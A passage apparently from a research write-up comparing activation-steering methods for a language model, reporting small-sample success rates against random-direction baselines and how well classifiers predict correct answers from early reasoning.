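Another adapter was trained using the score-function gradient with a reward for the whole sequence, so the training should have accounted for changes in the text. The reward rose during training. On 12 new tasks with four samples each, the adapter succeeded in 23 of 48 samples (47.9%), compared with 22 (45.8%) for a random direction of the same size and 21 (43.8%) without steering. A test of this size would reliably detect only a rise of more than 25 percentage points.

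The pushes were also very weak. Kirin added them only at the last token of the prompt, and most directions typically changed each entry of the activation by 0.0003 or less. Even the rescaled classifier direction typically changed each entry by only 0.016. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors on 2,048 texts per step, applied them throughout the text, and obtained large improvements. Kirin's result is therefore weak evidence about whether training on outcomes works, but it shows that a rising reward during training does not replace a test on new questions.

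The classifier results are more relevant to value functions. On one set of logic questions, a classifier in Kirin's study ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 76% of the time from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. In Nwadike and colleagues' model, this ranking accuracy reached 94% by the end of the reasoning. But a network can predict how a text will end from signs that have no influence on the ending. Steering along such classifiers' weights did not reliably improve answers in either study, and in Kirin's small test, steering along the gradient of a classifier's score did no better than steering in a random direction.
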